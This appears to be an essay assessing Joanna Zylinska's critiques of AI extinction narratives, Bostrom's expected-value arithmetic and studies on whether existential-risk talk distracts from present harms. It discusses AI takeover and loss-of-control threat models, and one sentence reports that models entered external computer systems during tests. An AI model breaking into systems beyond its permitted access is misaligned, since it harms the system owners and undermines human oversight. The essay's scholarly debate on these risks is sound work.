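In 1998 I. J. Good took back his claim that man's survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. Writing about himself in the third person, he said he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". Zylinska quotes this note alongside a complaint by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who named the "singularity", that "we" were not thinking hard enough about what could go wrong. She argues that such warnings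 invoke a "strangely unified 'we'" that makes all of humanity both the culprit and the victim.

Her objection is strong where "we" means the people who cause the danger. Most people have never built an AI system, and nobody asked them whether anyone should. Good's own explanation, international competition, points to governments and the organisations that work for them. Tegmark gives even better evidence for her view, because his guess would narrow "we" to hardly anyone. After an evening's argument at a party, he guessed that if superintelligent digital life takes over the universe in his lifetime, "it will be because of Larry's decisions", meaning Larry Page's.

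The warnings also came from a small group of people. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of *Life 3.0*, Leonardo Impett places the AI safety world in a tradition of physicists who popularise science, with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists", though he adds that AI researchers take part too. Musk, who was at that party, had already pledged money for safety research. Zylinska has good reason to ask why this group should speak for the species.

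The word works differently when it means the people who would die. Defenders of the existential-risk argument reply that extinction spares nobody, and Zylinska does not answer them. She mentions rich men who plan to flee to bunkers in New Zealand, but a bunker helps only in a disaster that some people survive. Her objection does apply to existential catastrophes that stop short of extinction, such as Tegmark's permanent surveillance state, which would have rulers as well as victims.

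Zylinska herself uses the unified "we". She describes the Anthropocene Imperative as "a call to us humans" about a crisis that "we have at least partly authored", which again groups the coal-company owner with the Maldivian fisherman. In her conclusion she puts "we" in quotation marks and grants that there may be no unified "us". Calling for action on a planetary problem is hard without the word, but writers who use it can at least make clear whom they mean.

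Zylinska admires *Shapeshifting AI*, an artwork by the feminist collective voidLab that tries to break up this "we". In it, a machine voice declares that alienation has been a source of power for people whom society had already alienated. Zylinska thinks this challenges the idea of a single humanity with a single set of goals.

Diplomats have since begun to do something similar. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in the small island state of Barbados, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) quotes him on the need for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They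 also proposed regional pools of computer chips so that poorer countries could build and test their own AI.

Zylinska might have objected to the title of the summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but the delegates did not treat humanity as a single actor. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres said that countries are not equally able to deal with the dangers and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. His concerns include weapons and falsehoods as well as loss of control, so his call does not endorse Bostrom's position. It does show that concern about advanced AI is no longer confined to Silicon Valley.

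### The "AI present"

The rest of the book mentions extinction only in passing. Zylinska says she is reluctant to ask whether "they" are going to get "us". Discussing the artist Katja Novitskova, whose installations include diagrams of extinction, she imagines art for an intelligence that does not exist yet. For her own project, *View from the Window*, she paid a hundred workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for tiny tasks, to photograph the view from wherever they were. She suggests that such workers may one day smash their virtual windows, and asks whether that would count as the "AI breakout" that researchers fear. In the conclusion she says we should worry less about AI futures than about "the AI present", in which companies collect everyone's data and feed it to their machines.

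This contrast between present and future was reasonable in 2020. AI could recognise faces and win at Go, but could do little in the world without people directing it. Ng's joke about Mars also depended on the danger being remote. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and have settled mathematical problems that had been open for over a century. In 2026, several laboratories also disclosed that their models had entered real external computer systems during tests.

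Official opinion has also changed. The UN has appointed a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts from different regions and disciplines (UN India, *India AI Impact Summit*). In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users (*From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe).

Human extinction through AI is still a forecast, and nobody can calculate its probability from a list of security incidents. But Zylinska called "any exploration of the threats posed to humanity by AI" speculative, and that is no longer true, because researchers can now study how real systems behave when they act in ways nobody intended. She called the threats speculative partly because human-level AI did not exist, but a system does not have to match people at everything to break into a company's computers.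 Anyone who follows her advice to worry about present-day AI now has to worry about loss of control as well.

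## Later writing, 2021 to 2026, and whether extinction talk sidelines present harms

After *AI Art*, Zylinska turned from stories about superintelligence to photography, perception and what artists do with AI. Her interviews and articles no longer mention Bostrom. She still mentions extinction, often in a sentence at most, and her strongest objection to talk of a single end for everyone is a remark from 2021.

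### Apocalypses that have already happened

In *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent*, an interview for the journal *Culture Machine*, Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann (2021) asked Zylinska how *AI Art* was connected to her earlier books. She replied that they were all counter-apocalyptic. She said that the apocalypse does not come to everyone in the same way or at the same time, and that many groups "have already experienced different forms of apocalypse and extinction".

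She gave no examples, but there are many in history. Kerry Mackereth, who co-hosts the feminist technology podcast The Good Robot, raises the famines of the British Empire in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. Mackereth complains that people still do not see such mass suffering as an existential risk to the groups that went through it.

Bostrom's classification does not allow for that idea. In his 2013 paper he again counts genocide as a local disaster, and he prints a graph of world population on which the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible. His reason for treating extinction differently comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because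 only the second would prevent the rest of human history, whereas most people think it is between peace and the first war.

This reasoning gives Zylinska some support. If extinction is so bad because it is permanent, then the end of a single people is bad for the same reason, though the loss is much smaller. That people loses its whole future, however quickly the world's population recovers.

Human extinction would still kill everyone, and past apocalypses are evidence that the danger is real. Many peoples lost their land and lives to newcomers with better weapons, who often cared more about getting resources than about killing anyone. People who fear superintelligence expect something similar to happen to everybody.

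Zylinska took some threats seriously. In the same interview she called Covid-19 a "very real threat" to health and existence, and noted that air travel had helped to spread it. She added that "corona-capitalism" had made life harder for workers who were already insecure, so people faced the same virus in very different circumstances.

### From "Death by AI?" to collapse

In *The Perception Machine*, Zylinska (2023) argues that people who ask whether photography has a future are partly asking whether humans have one. In her introduction, she lists "Death by AI?" among several possible futures, along with climate collapse, another pandemic, a planetary war and "a sunnier tomorrow". She writes that AI creates an illusion of sentience, wrapped in a "misty cloud of existential promises and threats". She had called AI research a displacement activity in *AI Art*. Here she suggests that photography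 can be a "displacement object", which carries people's worry about a changing world while seeming to hold it off.

In the first chapter she describes a return of "existential finalisms", meaning visions of a final end. Her examples include the sixth mass extinction of species, Covid-19, nuclear obliteration and the heat death of the universe. These may resemble one another as stories, but they differ greatly in evidence and timing. A nuclear war could happen this year, whereas the heat death of the universe is extremely far off. Zylinska's grouping hides these differences, which anyone deciding what to do about the threats needs to know.

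The book also discusses her AI-assisted remake of *La Jetée*, Chris Marker's film about a man caught up in an attempt to save the survivors of a world war. Zylinska and Vertedor explain how she made it in *Talking to Joanna Zylinska*, a 2023 interview for the journal Umática. She had one AI model redraw the film's still photographs and gave its opening line to GPT-2, an early language model, which wrote a new script. GPT-2 kept muddling genders and pronouns, so a "very masculine story of salvation" turned into what she calls a gender-fluid counter-apocalypse. Using AI to make fun of rescue stories was new for her. The interview contains little else about extinction beyond a jibe at "bombastic salvationisms", and she repeats her preference for regulation over corporate "AI ethics".

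In *After AI Art*, Zylinska (2024) mentions the survival of the species in one clause, at the end of a list of anxieties that begins with loss of income. She mentions the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023, but treats it as a bid for national prestige and does not discuss the dangers on its agenda. She complains that governments and companies tell "hype or horror stories" about AI and leave out play. Her tone is milder than in 2020 because she now thinks everyone lives inside an "AI loop" and nobody can criticise the technology from outside. She hopes AI will be a creative force but says there is no guarantee it will not be destructive.

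Zylinska (2025) makes a larger concession in *Bio-AI*, an article about "data animism", her name for the way huge moving images made with AI can give gallery visitors a sense of being alive. At the start, she lists "the threat of human extinction" and AI's use of natural resources among "justifiable concerns". On the next page, however, she denies that AI threatens human autonomy in "some dystopian, science-fictional future" and says it already affects the survival of people and other species through the resources it consumes, the data it extracts and the social relations it changes.

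She supports this with the political theorist Achille Mbembe's idea of "necropolitics", in which states and companies decide who may live and who must die. She contrasts research on postponing death, which mainly benefits the very rich, with poor communities on coasts where the sea is rising. The contrast is fair, but AI could both do harm now and threaten human autonomy later. She gives no figures for how much of the present harm comes from AI. In an endnote, she calls her earlier criticism of AI art and the stories around it "unsparing" and says that the context has since changed, but she does not say that she has changed her mind about Bostrom.

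In May 2026 Zylinska and Milani returned to the habit of apocalyptic thinking. Zylinska thinks many people now speak of "collapse" where they once spoke of apocalypse. Talk of collapse sounds more scientific and promises no New Jerusalem, but she thinks it involves the same claim to know how things will end. Apocalyptic stories caused fear and urgency, whereas stories of collapse more often leave people tired and resigned. Her film */collapse* (2026) explores that mood through posts on a Reddit forum of the same name. She also thinks the figure she calls Man has grown more aggressive under Trump's second presidency, and recommends ridicule as one response.

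This criticism applies fairly to people who are sure that everything is ending, but not to most writing on existential risk, which discusses probabilities. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and admits that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgment. Someone who accepts these estimates expects humanity to survive and wants to improve its chances.

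Zylinska also says that the world "has always been in a state of collapse", though different groups have felt it at different times and with different force. She had already made the point about different groups in 2021. Saying that the world is always collapsing makes the word "collapse" less useful, because we can no longer use it to distinguish a final crisis from an ordinary one.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

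Zylinska's advice in *AI Art* to worry about the "AI present" is part of a wider complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already under way. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint could be about the logic of the existential-risk argument, public opinion, or money and laws.

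The logic can certainly push present harms aside. Bostrom assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time. If a life lasts about a hundred years, the number of possible future lives is

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

He then imagines reducing the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

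10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability far too small to detect. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlements and minds that run on computers.

Suppose a health charity could save 10,000 people for certain with a given sum of money. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project to prevent extinction would match that by lowering the risk by 10,000 ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in a trillion. Almost any safety project could claim to do that, and nobody could disprove the claim. Bostrom says that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects" that do less good than they might. He proposes maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a rule he calls "maxipok".

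Bostrom describes maxipok as a rule of thumb and says that there are clearly other moral ends. His calculation also depends on assumptions he states openly, including that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. Many people believe that they owe more to the living than to people who may never be born. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives, and the health charity is the much better choice.

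The length of the future matters just as much. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out to show how such estimates become inflated. They could be inflated if the danger never goes away. If humanity faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about ten more centuries. With a billion people in each, that makes about 10¹⁰ future lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in this century's risk would save about a hundred of them. Defenders reply that the danger will fall once humanity has learned to handle its new technologies, and the enormous totals depend on that happening.

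The case for AI safety can, however, rest on the people now alive, without counting enormous numbers of future people. If safety work could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of them. Concern for the living would then be a reason to do the work, and the dispute would be about how big the risk is and whether the work reduces it.

Zylinska does not use Bostrom's calculation as evidence. The calculation shows how someone could reason their way to neglecting present harms, but not that anyone has done so.

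### What happens to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public opinion in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

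People in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than existential ones. The headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 of a point, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third experiment, this rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

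In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. It also used a better measure, since each participant rated every statement instead of just one from each category. But it included no British participants, so it cannot rule out a small effect in Britain.

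The paper's title therefore overstates its findings a little. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A commentator on the forum LessWrong overstated the case in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about bias or job losses, but they cannot show what years of such headlines would do.

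Talk of extinction may not even be a good way to win attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want people to act, so they have a practical interest in getting this right. If they are right, extinction talk competes poorly for the public's attention, though campaigners who rely on it may be wasting their chance to be heard.

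### Money and laws

A person can be very worried about both deepfakes and extinction, but a foundation cannot spend the same million pounds twice, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Few people make these decisions, and a survey of the public provides little information about them. A better test would be to track the same funders, newspapers and legislatures over time and see whether they did less about present harms as they began to address extinction risk.

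Extinction warnings have reached policymakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe how a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". A year later, in October 2024, the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who campaigns on existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. This is evidence that the warnings have influence, but policymakers can add extinction risk to their agenda without dropping present harms from it.

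Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, and to fine the companies that make them. On 2 December a ban under the same Act took effect on "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce fake nude pictures of real people. Lawmakers can evidently address a present harm and the most advanced systems in one law. Nobody knows whether they would have protected people from present harms sooner or better without the warnings about extinction.

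### Two other ways to connect present and future harm

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticise the field at greater length than Zylinska does, in *Calamity Theory* (2021). They focus on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, while she mostly attacks the stories. They told The Good Robot that the definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not to humans or animals, and that Bostrom's idea of intelligence is too narrow. Woods also found it ironic that the transhumanist version of the argument makes superintelligence both the worst danger and the goal. Schuster shares Zylinska's doubts about aligning AI with human goals, and adds that humans have not aligned their values with those of other animals either.

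In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book, Schuster and Woods complain that existential-risk researchers never ask what "existential" means. Existentialist philosophers used the word for the experience of living in a body, with no guarantee of safety or meaning. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront concrete suffering from causes such as colonialism, racism and poverty.

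The point about the word is weak, since "existential risk" can simply mean a risk to existence. The conclusion is also too strong, because an asteroid on course for the Earth would be worth deflecting before it made anyone suffer. Schuster and Woods are more convincing when they recommend care, because they admit that care can also be a form of control and that philosophy alone will not stop a catastrophe. They also want collective decisions at a planetary level.

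The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the choice between present and future harm. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she distinguishes the "decisive" risk of the familiar superintelligence takeover from an "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society could have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

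If she is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and Bostrom's arithmetic would apply to it too. Her account is close to Zylinska's claim in *Bio-AI* that the technology already affects who survives, but it includes steps researchers could look for, such as a loss of trust that makes the next crisis harder to manage. It is hard to show that the harms would combine in this way, because societies have lived through much manipulation and economic disruption without collapsing for good.

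Zylinska would probably also object to the ending, because Kasirzadeh still measures present harms by the final catastrophe they might cause. A woman whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is wronged even if this never contributes to the fall of civilisation.
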